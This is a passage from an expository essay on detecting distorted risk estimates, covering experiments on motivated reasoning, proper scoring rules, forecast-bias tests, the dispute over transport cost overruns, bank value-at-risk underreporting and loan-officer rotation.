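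Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony (the early group), and others only afterwards (the late group). Plaintiffs' guesses were higher than defendants' by about $18,600 in the early group and about $6,900 in the late group. The early group failed to settle in 28% of cases, against 6% for the late group. Everyone had the same information and the same reward for accuracy, so knowing their side must have changed how they read the evidence. An engineer who learns that a launch date is fixed before she opens the test results reads them in the same way as the early group read the testimony.

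Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, came closer to the situation of a professional adviser. They first gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. The difference is modest, but the set-up was unlikely to produce a large one. The cases were hypothetical, the consent form mentioned bias, and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction. Moore and colleagues did not pay the auditors for accuracy, so the results don't show whether they believed their answers or wrote what they thought they should.

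A second experiment did pay for accuracy. The 112 participants, recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, worked in groups of four, as the buyer of a company, the seller, and an adviser to each. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller stated what they thought the company was worth, and the advisers made public recommendations. Each adviser then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned a $3 bonus if their private valuation came within $3 million of the valuation by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million.

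Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The gap was $7.8 million, although both sides had the same papers and the same bonus. The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but they thought it accounted for only about $1 million of the gap.

Because participants were assigned to sides at random, these figures also separate motivated reasoning from ordinary misjudgement. The two sides' valuations average $13.7 million, $0.3 million below the experts' valuation. If the roles biased the two sides equally in opposite directions, each side's bias was about $3.9 million and their shared error was about $0.3 million. The average then estimates the disinterested belief, which nobody can observe in a single team. A leader could make the same estimate by giving two teams identical evidence and opposite stakes, though few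 would make the effort.

Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 112 people, and this time they asked the buyers and sellers for a paid private valuation as well. This gives a direct comparison of what the same people said in public and in private about the same quantity:

| | Buyers | Sellers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public valuation | $12.6 million | $18.2 million | $5.6 million |
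| Private valuation, paid for accuracy | $11.0 million | $18.4 million | $7.4 million |

The article gives slightly different public averages elsewhere, but on either set of figures the gap does not shrink in private. These people seem to have believed what they said. The advisers could also bet money that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and 57% did, although only 25% were that close.

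Part of this may be anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Advisers read their client's valuation before giving their own, and the two were strongly correlated. But the advisers' role still made a difference after Moore and colleagues adjusted for the client's figure. Advisers on a flat fee were also about as biased as those whose pay depended on the price, though this evidence is limited because each combination of role and pay scheme had only about nine advisers. The result fits the earlier argument in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

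Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. In two experiments, a total of 688 participants took a difficult test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, all participants privately estimated how they had done and were paid for accuracy. Those who expected to have to persuade someone were more overconfident. The researchers also gave participants imprecise feedback on their results, and those whose confidence it raised by chance were more persuasive. A team preparing to defend its estimate to a board may therefore come to believe the risk is lower before it presents, and that belief may make it more persuasive.

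### What a paid private answer can show

These experiments suggest a test that a leader could borrow. She takes the official estimate, then asks for another in private and pays for accuracy. If the private answer is closer to the truth, the reporter knew better than the official estimate implied. If it is the same as the official one, the reporter was sincere, and the remaining error is either motivated reasoning or an ordinary mistake. In the example from the first section, the true risk is 5% and the team reports 1%. Each possible private answer has an obvious reading and at least one rival:

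| Paid private answer | Obvious reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The team knew the risk and understated it by four points | The payment made the team look at the evidence again, and its belief changed |
| 2% | It understated the risk by one point and was sincerely wrong by three | The payment moved it only part of the way to its real belief |
| 1% | It reported what it believed | The payment was too small, or the team did not trust the promise of privacy |

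The size of the payment is a serious problem when risks are small. Economists usually pay for probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives people the highest expected payment if they state exactly what they believe. A common one is:

payment = $100 × (1 − (outcome − stated probability)²)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes one probability and states another loses, on average, $100 times the square of the difference. Saying 40% when she believes 50% costs her $1. Saying 1% when she believes 2% costs her one cent, although it halves the risk she reports. Even with a prize of $10,000 she would lose only $1, and no sensible engineer would contradict her official report to save that. If the event is repeatable, a leader can ask how many of the next thousand trials will fail and deduct 10 cents times the square of the error.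 The same understatement, 10 failures when she expects 20, then costs her $10. This doesn't work for a disaster that may happen once or never.

However, larger payments do not always close the gap. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side to argue. Debaters' private beliefs about the facts moved towards their assigned side. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted despite a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy and an hour of hearing the other side. This is good evidence that some motivated beliefs are sincere.

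The effect of privacy is harder to test. In Moore and colleagues' second experiment with advisers, the private valuations of those who never met their clients leaned towards the client by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. The behaviour of the managers who relabelled their pay for anonymous strangers suggests that a reporter may also repeat her official figure in private just to avoid looking inconsistent. Asking for the private estimate first helps, because she then has no official figure to defend.

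An honest reporter can give different answers privately and officially. The uncertain team in the first section had a best guess of 1% and an expected value of 2%. If the leader officially asks for a best guess, but the private payment falls with the square of the error, an honest team will say 1% officially and 2% privately. The leader needs to ask for the same quantity both times and choose a payment that rewards reporting it honestly.

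Offering to pay for honesty can also change the relationship between superior and subordinate. *Think Twice before Going for Incentives* reports an experiment in which a superior's decision to pay for truthful cost reports encouraged honesty but also sent subordinates a signal that discouraged it. A leader who announces a bonus for candour may lead her staff to think that candour is optional.

### From the laboratory to a real risk estimate

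Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public who met once, stood to gain a few dollars, and had no promotion at stake. The studies may therefore understate distortion by managers, who have far more to gain when they have a project to save. But a manager, unlike someone who rolls a die in private, can also be found out, since an inquiry may read his emails years later. Laboratory studies alone can't show which effect is larger.

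Real risk estimates also involve more uncertainty than these experiments. The subordinate in a budget experiment knows that the cost is $50, so he has to notice that he is lying when he writes $60. An engineer whose evidence supports anything from 1% to 6% can choose 1% without deciding to lie. Motivated reasoning is therefore probably more common, relative to outright lying, in real risk estimates than in the budget and dice experiments, and an investigator will find fewer people who privately believed a clearly different number.

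A leader shouldn't use the share of liars in an experiment as her starting probability that a particular report was distorted. In the budget experiments, that share depended on whether subordinates stated a cost or proposed a split, and on whether they could see their superior's pay. A company's own history of estimates is a better source for a starting figure.

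## Comparing a record of estimates with what happened

A leader needs a list of her company's past estimates and their outcomes. If the list is long enough, she can use it to measure quite precisely whether her teams' estimates run high or low. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such a list can also reveal lying, mostly using data on the costs of railways, bridges and roads.

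### The basic test for bias

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out the standard test. An analyst takes a set of past forecasts and fits the straight line that best predicts the outcomes from them:

outcome = a + b × forecast + leftover error

If the forecasts are right on average at every level, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. The analyst tests together whether a and b differ from these values by more than chance would explain.

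If a team always reports risks two percentage points too low, the intercept is 2 and the slope is 1. If it always reports half the true risk, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 2. If four levels of management each cut an accurate estimate by 20%, as in the first section, the slope at the top is about 2.4. A slope below 1 usually means that the forecasts are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low.

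Mincer and Zarnowitz, for example, examined forecasts of American companies' spending on plant and equipment from 1953 to 1962. The forecasts averaged $32.0 billion and actual spending averaged $32.6 billion, so comparing the averages would show almost nothing wrong. But the fitted line had an intercept of about 13.3 and a slope of about 0.6. On that line, a forecast of $40 billion corresponded to actual spending of about $37.5 billion, and a forecast of $25 billion to about $28.4 billion.

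Mincer and Zarnowitz also used the fitted line to correct forecasts. If the line has a slope of 2, a leader can double the team's estimates without knowing why they are wrong. This works only while the team keeps reporting the same way. A team that wants her to act on a low number can halve its figures again once it learns she is doubling them.

The line still shows only the total error, not how much of it comes from misjudgement and how much from distortion. Suppose a team always believes the risk is two-fifths of its true level and reports half of what it believes. The slope is then 5, which is the product of a factor of 2.5 from misjudgement and a factor of 2 from distortion.

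### Honest estimates that fail the test

The test assumes that the forecaster wants to minimize her average squared error, which means reporting the average of what she expects. That is a poor aim when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other.

Suppose an engineer must estimate how many of a hospital's 1,000 new pumps will fail next year, so that the hospital can stock spares. Each missing pump costs the hospital nine times as much as each unused spare. She thinks any number of failures from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the average is 50. If the hospital stocks 50 spares, there is about a 50% chance that it will need one more. Another spare is worth buying because it would save 9 if needed and waste only 1 if not. She should keep raising her figure until the chance of needing another spare falls to 10%, because the expected saving (0.1 × 9) then equals the expected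 waste (0.9 × 1). That happens at 90 pumps, the 90th percentile of what she expects.

If she does this every year, her figure will be too high nine years out of ten, by 40 pumps on average. She fails the test for bias even though she understands the pumps perfectly and doesn't want to mislead anyone. Her 90 is an honest answer if the hospital asked how many spares to stock, but if it asked how many failures to expect, she should have said that her figure included a margin.

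Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) showed in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that the standard tests of whether forecasters use information well can mislead when errors in one direction are even slightly worse for the forecaster than errors in the other. The tests therefore have little power to distinguish a forecaster who uses information badly from one who has more reason to avoid errors in one direction.

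Their solution was to turn the test round. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), they assumed that the forecaster uses her information well, and worked out what costs would make her forecasts the best ones to give. A formula for the cost of an error, called a loss function, might be:

loss = α × (size of error)^p if the outcome is above the forecast

loss = (1 − α) × (size of error)^p if the outcome is below the forecast

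With p = 1 the cost grows in proportion to the error, and with p = 2 it grows with the square. If α is 0.5, equal errors in either direction cost the same. For the hospital's pumps, p is 1 and α is 0.9, so an error in one direction costs nine times as much as an equal error in the other (0.9 against 0.1).

When p is 1, the simplest estimate of α is the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast. If 36 out of 40 did, the estimate is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.05. Equal losses from overestimates and underestimates would put α at 0.5, which is too far from 0.9 to be consistent with this record.

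Any such share will fit some value of α, so the method needs a further check. When Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied it to oil price forecasts, they added facts that the forecasters already knew, such as their own previous error and the previous oil price. If a forecaster uses her information well, her α should be the same whatever those facts were.

Suppose the engineer made 20 of her estimates after a year with many failures and 20 after a quiet year. If her figure was too high in 18 of each 20, both groups fit someone who treats an estimate that is too low as nine times as bad as one that is too high by the same amount. If it was too high in all 20 cases after a bad year but in only 12 of 20 after a quiet one, no single ratio fits well, and she was probably overreacting to the year before. Elliott and colleagues applied their method to official forecasts of budget deficits in seven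 large economies, and found that allowing for one kind of error to be worse than the other could change whether the forecasts passed a test of rationality.

The method doesn't identify whose losses the forecaster was weighing. An α of 0.9 could come from an engineer who cares about patients, or from one who would lose her job over a shortage while nobody counts the unused spares. Or she may sincerely but wrongly believe that about 90 pumps will fail, in which case the method wrongly attributes her honest mistake to a weighing of losses she never did. A leader can at least compare α with her own view of how bad each error is. If she thinks a missing pump is only twice as bad as an unused one, an α of 0.9, which implies it is nine times as bad, needs some other explanation.

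### The dispute over public works

Flyvbjerg's view that planners deliberately distort their forecasts rests partly on a record of this kind. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects, worth about $90 billion, completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998. It adjusted for inflation and measured each overrun against the budget at the time of the decision to build.

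| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. If we apply the method of Elliott and colleagues and assume that the loss from an error is proportional to its size, the planners acted as if overestimating by a dollar were about six times as bad as underestimating by a dollar.

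Flyvbjerg and colleagues then argued, by elimination, that the estimators had lied. They reasoned that honest technical mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low. Chance alone would produce errors as one-sided as these less than one time in a thousand, so they rejected poor data and imperfect methods as the explanation.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues next considered whether sincere optimism explained the overruns. Optimistic planners should learn from experience, but the overruns showed no significant trend over time, either in the 111 projects with a known decision date or in 246 projects ordered by completion date. The team found it hard to believe that a whole profession had stayed sincerely optimistic for 70 years.

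The remaining explanation was that people had an interest in low estimates. An approved project brings work to engineers and builders, American cities compete for limited federal grants, and planners seldom suffer for estimating too low. Some forecasters say they keep estimates down for the public's benefit, so that contractors have less to waste, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues count this as lying too. They concluded that lying best explained the record, but wrote that they had not given final proof and that researchers should question many forecasters about their intentions. In their abstract, they are less cautious and say that error cannot explain the underestimates.

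Sixteen years later, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked both the data and the conclusion. They objected, among other things, to the baseline. Planners have only a rough design when a government decides to build, so Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred to measure overruns from the budget when the contract is signed, which usually makes them smaller. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the purpose. The contract budget is fair for judging a builder, but a minister has only the earlier figure when she approves a project. They are right about what a leader needs, and the same reasoning applies to risk estimates. A leader should test the estimate she had when she decided, even if the team improved it a month later.

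The measured size of the problem depends on the dataset. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited work by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, whose larger dataset showed overruns in only 34% of 542 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that the institute had removed 56 projects with very large overruns and had assumed no early overrun wherever early costs were missing. They also pointed to a study Love had co-written, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects ran over even when overruns were measured from the contract. This part of the dispute does not overturn the finding that estimates for large transport projects tend to be too low.

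Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's other main explanation was that projects change after approval. A light-rail line in Los Angeles, for example, gained safer level crossings, better pavements and new fences that were not in the original budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that planners know projects grow and should allow for it. Each side may be right about different projects. A planner did not misjudge the original project if the council added a station after approval, but he did if he left out crossings that the safety rules were bound to require. An investigator would have to check each extra cost to see whether the planner could have foreseen it.

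The inference from one-sided errors to lying is much less secure. Suppose ten separate things could go wrong on a typical project, each with an 18% chance of happening and each adding 15.6% to the cost. A planner who leaves out all ten because each is unlikely will run over budget 86% of the time, and by 28% on average, as in the 2002 study. He may know the budget is too low, or he may never have added up the chances. The World Bank calls budgets like this the "EGAP-principle", for "everything goes according to plan". In 1987, the company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast.

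Competition between projects can also make honest estimates look biased. Suppose two cities propose rival projects that would each actually cost $100 million. Their planners are honest but imprecise, and each is equally likely to estimate $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. If the government funds whichever project looks cheaper, the winning estimate will be too low five times out of nine and too high only once in nine. With ten cities, it will be too low 98% of the time. The 2002 study covered only completed projects, so it can't rule this out.

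Comparing types of project doesn't separate lying from honest error either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that roads might have smaller overruns because American states often get road money by formula, while rail lines and bridges more often have to win approval. Planners who lie to win approval would produce that difference, but so would honest planners if funders pick the project that looks cheapest.

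The evidence that planners did not learn is weaker than it looks, because a test on only 111 widely scattered projects could easily miss a real improvement. If the decision dates had a standard deviation of 15 years, the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points per decade in the average overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have since enlarged their dataset to more than 2,000 projects and say that the original results hold, so planners probably did learn little. But the planners' funders don't seem to have learned much either. If experience teaches people, governments that had received low estimates for 70 years should have started adding a margin, and lying would have stopped working. The funders may have known the estimates were too low and gone along with them. But if they were fooled for decades, planners could have been too.

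Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui went too far when they claimed that no evidence supported the charge of deception. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed people who worked on transit forecasts, and one planner admitted repeatedly raising the passenger estimates and lowering the cost estimates to satisfy a local politician. When the project disappointed, the politician told the press that he had relied on his staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues heard similar accounts in their interviews. These confessions are good evidence that some planners lie, but the people who confessed were not a representative sample, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

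By 2018, Flyvbjerg and colleagues were blaming both psychological and political bias and calling the two complementary. This position is more defensible than that of the 2002 paper, which had rejected optimism as a primary cause. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) said that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own projects, came from faulty methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) complained in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* that they had pointed out 14 statistical errors and their critics had ignored 13 of them. The complaint may be fair, but it has little bearing on what planners believed.

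A leader who finds a similar record in her own company should therefore consider lying only slightly more likely than she did before. Suppose 90% of lying teams and 70% of honest teams in her industry leave a record of low estimates. A lying team is then about 1.3 times as likely as an honest one to leave such a record, so if she first put the probability of lying at 20%, the record raises it to 24%.

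### Testing the motives of professional forecasters

Economic forecasters make new estimates every quarter and revise their old ones, while a transport planner may make only a handful in a career. Researchers can therefore test more detailed explanations of the forecasters' errors.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) built models in which forecasters shade their figures to look skilled, by imitating patterns typical of skilled forecasters. They rejected these models because the actual forecasts leaned towards patterns typical of forecasters with large errors. They thought psychological explanations fitted better.

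Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, studied inflation forecasts from a long-running American survey of professionals. Their main test compares each forecaster's revision with her later error. If she raises her forecast from 2% to 3%, inflation should be as likely to come in above 3% as below it. They found that individual forecasters revised too far, so after an increase like this one, inflation tended to come in below the new forecast.

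The average forecast, by contrast, moved too little. Both findings can be true because each forecaster has good reason to discount her own noisy information, but much of that noise cancels out in the average, which should therefore move more than it does. A leader who sees only a department's average estimate could conclude that her analysts are too timid when each of them is overreacting.

Broer and Kohlhas also found that the same forecasters overreacted to some public information, such as the previous average forecast, and underreacted to other public information. Strategic motives could explain why individuals revise too far, since a forecaster may exaggerate to stand out, but none of the strategic theories the paper examined fits this mixture. Those theories predict either that forecasters use public information properly or that they overreact to all news. Broer and Kohlhas could reproduce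 the mixture by assuming that forecasters are overconfident, both about their own information and about how it compares with other people's. The survey also asks forecasters how likely they think various outcomes are, and their answers provided some direct evidence of overconfidence.

In 2023, Gemmi and Valchev also found that professional forecasters overreact to their own information, and that they underreact to information everyone shares. But the bias was absent from forecasts made without strategic incentives. Gemmi and Valchev therefore reached a different conclusion, that forecasters deliberately make their published figures differ from one another's. They warned against treating those figures as what forecasters really expect.

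Gemmi and Valchev's comparison is more direct evidence about motive than Broer and Kohlhas's result, provided that the forecasts with and without incentives came from similar people with similar information. Broer and Kohlhas showed only that the strategic theories they tried don't fit, and another theory might. Economists have decades of forecasts from the same people about the same quantities, and they still disagree about whether those people mean what they report. A leader with thirty assorted risk estimates probably won't do better with statistics alone.

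### Disasters too rare to count

All these tests work only if outcomes vary. If a disaster has never happened, the record contains only safe trials, and you can only count them.

If each trial carries a 1% risk, the chance of 20 safe trials in a row is 0.99 to the 20th power, or 82%. A leader should therefore expect 20 safe trials whether the risk is 1% or zero. To exclude a 1% risk at the usual 95% confidence level, she needs 299 safe trials in a row, because a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time if the risk were 1%. Dividing three by the risk she wants to exclude gives approximately the number of safe trials she needs.

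| Risk per trial | Chance of 20 safe trials in a row | Safe trials needed to exclude the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 300,000 |

The space shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight. If the engineers were right that the main engines had a 1 in 300 chance of causing a failure on each flight, the chance of 24 flights without one was 92%. If the managers were right that the risk was 1 in 100,000, it was 99.98%. Having no failures was only 1.08 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', although the managers' estimate of the risk was more than 300 times lower.

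A failure would have been far more informative, because at least one engine failure in 25 flights would be about 320 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. A failure would have discredited the managers' figure, but it wouldn't have shown whether they had believed it.

Even risks that occasionally materialise take a long record to check. Suppose a team reports a 1% failure rate for every component it assesses, but the true rate is 2%. Among 100 components, the leader should expect one failure on the team's figure and two on the true one. Two or more failures would occur 26% of the time even if the team were right, so they are weak evidence that it understated the risk. With 1,000 components, the expected numbers are 10 and 20. If the leader queries the estimates whenever 16 or more components fail, she will catch the understatement about 84% of the time and wrongly query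 an accurate team about 5% of the time.

These figures are valid only if the trials are independent and the risk stays the same. Twenty test flights in warm weather are weak evidence about a launch in the cold, and a redesigned part has no record until it is tested again. If a team chose easy tests, a long run of successes may mostly reflect that choice.

A leader who can't wait for 300 trials can ask for forecasts of more common events that come before a disaster. The shuttle's rubber seals eroded on several flights before one failed completely, and engineers could have forecast how often and how deeply they would erode. Within a year or two, the leader would know whether those forecasts were too low. She would still be assuming that the team treats small and large risks the same way. A team with no reason to understate minor faults may have a strong reason to understate the risk estimate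 on which a launch depends.

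## Watching whether reports move when incentives change

An engineer who honestly misjudges a risk should misjudge it by about the same amount whether or not her bonus depends on the answer. A leader can therefore run an incentive test by comparing reports made before and after a change in rewards, as long as no new information about the risk arrived in between. The leader doesn't need to know the true risk or what the engineer privately thinks.

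### Telling a change in rewards from a change in the facts

Suppose a firm ends launch bonuses in one department and keeps them in another. Over the next year, the average estimated failure rate rises from 1% to 3% in the department that lost its bonuses, and from 1% to 1.5% in the other. News that reached both departments, such as an accident at a competitor, would explain the half-point rise they share. The remaining 1.5 points are the estimated effect of ending the bonuses. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two departments' estimates would have risen equally if the firm had kept both departments' bonuses.

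That assumption fails if the firm abolished the bonuses because of an accident in that department, since its engineers then learned something that the others didn't. It also fails if engineers who liked the bonuses leave and their replacements are better or worse at judging risks. The risk itself may also change, because a team that no longer rushes to earn a bonus may build a safer product. The true risk then falls just as the reports become more honest, so the estimate may hardly move.

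The best evidence comes from cases where rewards change for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as at a date or threshold set years earlier. Several studies of such cases look at banks, which also keep unusually good records of their estimates and losses.

### Banks that estimate their own trading risk

A bank needs enough capital, its owners' money rather than borrowed money, to absorb its losses. Regulators let large banks calculate their trading risk with their own models, then base part of each bank's capital requirement on the result. The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in 100. Bankers call a day with a bigger loss an exception.

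A bank with an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, which is roughly a year. If each day carries an independent 1% chance, the chance of no exceptions at all is 0.99 to the 250th power, or 8.1%. Adding the chances of one, two, three and four exceptions brings the total to 89.2%. The bank will therefore have five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years, and ten or more in only about one year in 4,000. The international Basel rules sort banks into three zones at these numbers:

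| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance if losses exceed the limit on 1% of days | Chance if losses exceed it on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.025% | 3.0% |

The last column describes a bank that has exceptions twice as often as it claims. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a limit only 12% too low would cause this. Such a bank is about five times as likely as an accurate one to have five or more exceptions, but the count doesn't show whether the bank knew its limit was too low. Large losses also come in clusters, because many models built in good faith fail together when markets become volatile, so honest banks have bad years more often than the table implies.

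In the Green zone, a bank needs capital equal to three times its reported ten-day value-at-risk. The multiplier rises through the Yellow zone and reaches four in the Red zone. Suppose the true ten-day figure is $100 million. In the Green zone, a bank that reports it honestly needs $300 million, while a bank that reports $80 million needs only $240 million. If exceptions then raise the underreporting bank's multiplier, it needs more capital than the honest bank only once the multiplier passes 3.75, and at the maximum it needs $320 million. Supervisors can also demand more data or make the bank stop using its model, so the full penalty is larger. Even so, Sizova (2021) concluded in *Banks' Next Top Model* that the penalties in practice encourage banks to underreport.

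In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks understate their risk when short of capital. They collected 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank that reports its risk accurately should average 0.63 exceptions (days when losses exceed its reported value-at-risk) a quarter. These banks averaged 0.54, but the average was 0.09 up to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

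When a bank started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter (days when its losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk). On the researchers' assumptions, this corresponds to understating value-at-risk by about 20%. Reckless trading alone can't explain the extra exceptions, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. The comparison also controlled for lasting differences in skill between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

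It could not rule out that some banks were simply less prepared for the crisis. Such banks would have lost capital as their models failed, without anyone intending to mislead. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at the boundary between the Green and Yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect about one more and still stay Green, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four expects to turn Yellow anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. The quality of banks' models should not change abruptly between three and four exceptions.

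Banks with four to eight recent exceptions averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The gap was almost as large among banks closer to the boundary, at 2.48 for those with four to seven and 0.50 for those with two or three. Only 24 of the 445 observations had four to eight exceptions, or about five for each count, so the evidence is less decisive than these gaps suggest. Banks with many recent exceptions probably do have worse models, which could produce a steep but smooth rise, and it is hard to distinguish that from a sudden jump with so few cases. However, the researchers found no meaningful jump when they put the boundary elsewhere.

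With the crisis left out, the link between capital and exceptions was no longer distinguishable from zero after adjusting for differences between banks and quarters. The results are good evidence that weak banks reported too little risk during the crisis, but honest failures at badly prepared banks could explain part of the effect. Sizova found that after American regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported less risk and had more exceptions. This case doesn't isolate the effect of incentives either, because the new rules also affected what banks had to report.

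Begley and colleagues suggest judging each bank's exceptions against the average for all banks in the same quarter. A leader can compare her own teams in the same way. If every team underestimated its delays in the year a supplier went bankrupt, the bankruptcy is the likely cause. If one team's error was three times as large as the others', she should ask what that team stood to gain.

### Choosing a softer model

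A bank can also lower its reported risk without reporting a false number, because the rules let it choose how to calculate that risk. Suppose the daily results of a trading portfolio had a standard deviation of $10 million in each of the last three years and $20 million in the year before that. If results follow a normal distribution, the 99% limit is 2.33 times the standard deviation. A model that uses only last year's data gives a limit of $23 million. Over all four years, the standard deviation is $13.2 million, which gives a limit of $31 million. The Basel rules require at least one year of data, so the bank may use either period, and the shorter one cuts its reported risk by about a quarter.

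Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, gathered information on such choices from the public reports of 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019. By their most conservative estimates, three choices went with higher reported risk:

| More cautious choice | Alternative | Difference in reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating many random market scenarios | Other methods, such as replaying past market movements | 10% higher |
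| Scaling up a one-day figure to ten days | Calculating the ten-day figure directly | 13% higher |
| Using more than a year of data | Using the minimum of one year | 50% higher |

Banks with little capital were about 30% less likely, on average, to make the cautious choice. Outside periods of severe stress, the softer methods seldom led to enough exceptions to bring a penalty. The 50% figure is the least reliable. Only one bank changed the length of its record during the period, so the figure comes from comparing different banks, some of which may have held riskier portfolios. The 2026 version of the article adds that banks with a softer simulation method had more market risk but reported less of it, so safer trading does not explain their choice of method.

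Supervision seems to limit the practice. Where there were more supervisors per bank, weak and strong banks used similar models. Weak banks were also no more likely than strong ones to switch to a softer model when the change needed a supervisor's approval.

Whether a softer model distorts the report depends on why the bank chose it. An analyst who thinks last year is the best guide to next year, and so reports $23 million, is sincere. If he thinks $31 million is closer to the truth but uses the shorter record to save capital, he is reporting less than he believes, even though his arithmetic is correct. AI developers have similar discretion when they score tests of their models. A leader can limit this discretion by making a team choose its method before it sees any results. If the team has already seen results, she can ask for the estimate under every reasonable method.

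### Loan officers who expect a successor

A leader can also change a subordinate's incentives by arranging for someone else to take over the work. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found that loan officers at a commercial bank reported more bad news, and did so more accurately, when they expected to hand a borrower over to a colleague. The bank records described in a 2008 draft of the article cover 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms in Argentina.

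Each officer recommended how much to lend to her firms and rated their risk of default every month, so a bad rating reflected badly on her own lending. She could choose a rating from 1, the lowest risk, to 3, but firms already in default had to get a 4 or a 5. The bank's policy recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years, and 58% of the relationships that reached the 34th month ended within the next three months. An officer who has just taken on a firm has no reason to hide its troubles. As the three years run out, an officer who has been concealing bad news must expect her successor to reveal it.

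Hertzberg and colleagues compared the ratings with later defaults, allowing for how other banks rated the same firms at the same time. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, a firm rated 2 was 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than a firm rated 1. By the end of the second year, that difference had disappeared. By the end of the third, with a handover close, it was 28 points.

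The handover date depended on when the officer had taken on the firm, not on how the firm was doing. The bank also had a computer rating, based on accounts, collateral and repayment history, that did not use the officer's judgement. This rating did not become more accurate as the handover approached, so the firms had not become easier to predict. Officers who ended up keeping their firms also gave more accurate ratings as the three years ran out, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve their reports.

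Officers had good reason to fear being exposed by a successor. An officer who downgraded a firm herself in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms, but the damage to her career was two to four times as great if her successor revealed the bad news. The oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less reputation left to build, did not change their reporting as a handover approached.

This study comes closest to a leader's problem, because the officers were subordinates judging risks for their own superiors. Its main weakness is that officers may have examined their firms more closely before a handover. Hertzberg and colleagues reply that the officers collected the same financial data throughout. But an officer might have asked a firm's owner harder questions in the third year, and the computer rating would not have recorded that.

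Rotation also has drawbacks. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri argue in *Costs of Job Rotation* (2020) that it disciplines people only when managers can verify the information involved. Otherwise, managers can't tell whether the old loan officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, and both may make less effort. A leader who rotates her risk analysts should therefore require each one to leave records that the next can check.

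### Figures that stop just short of a limit

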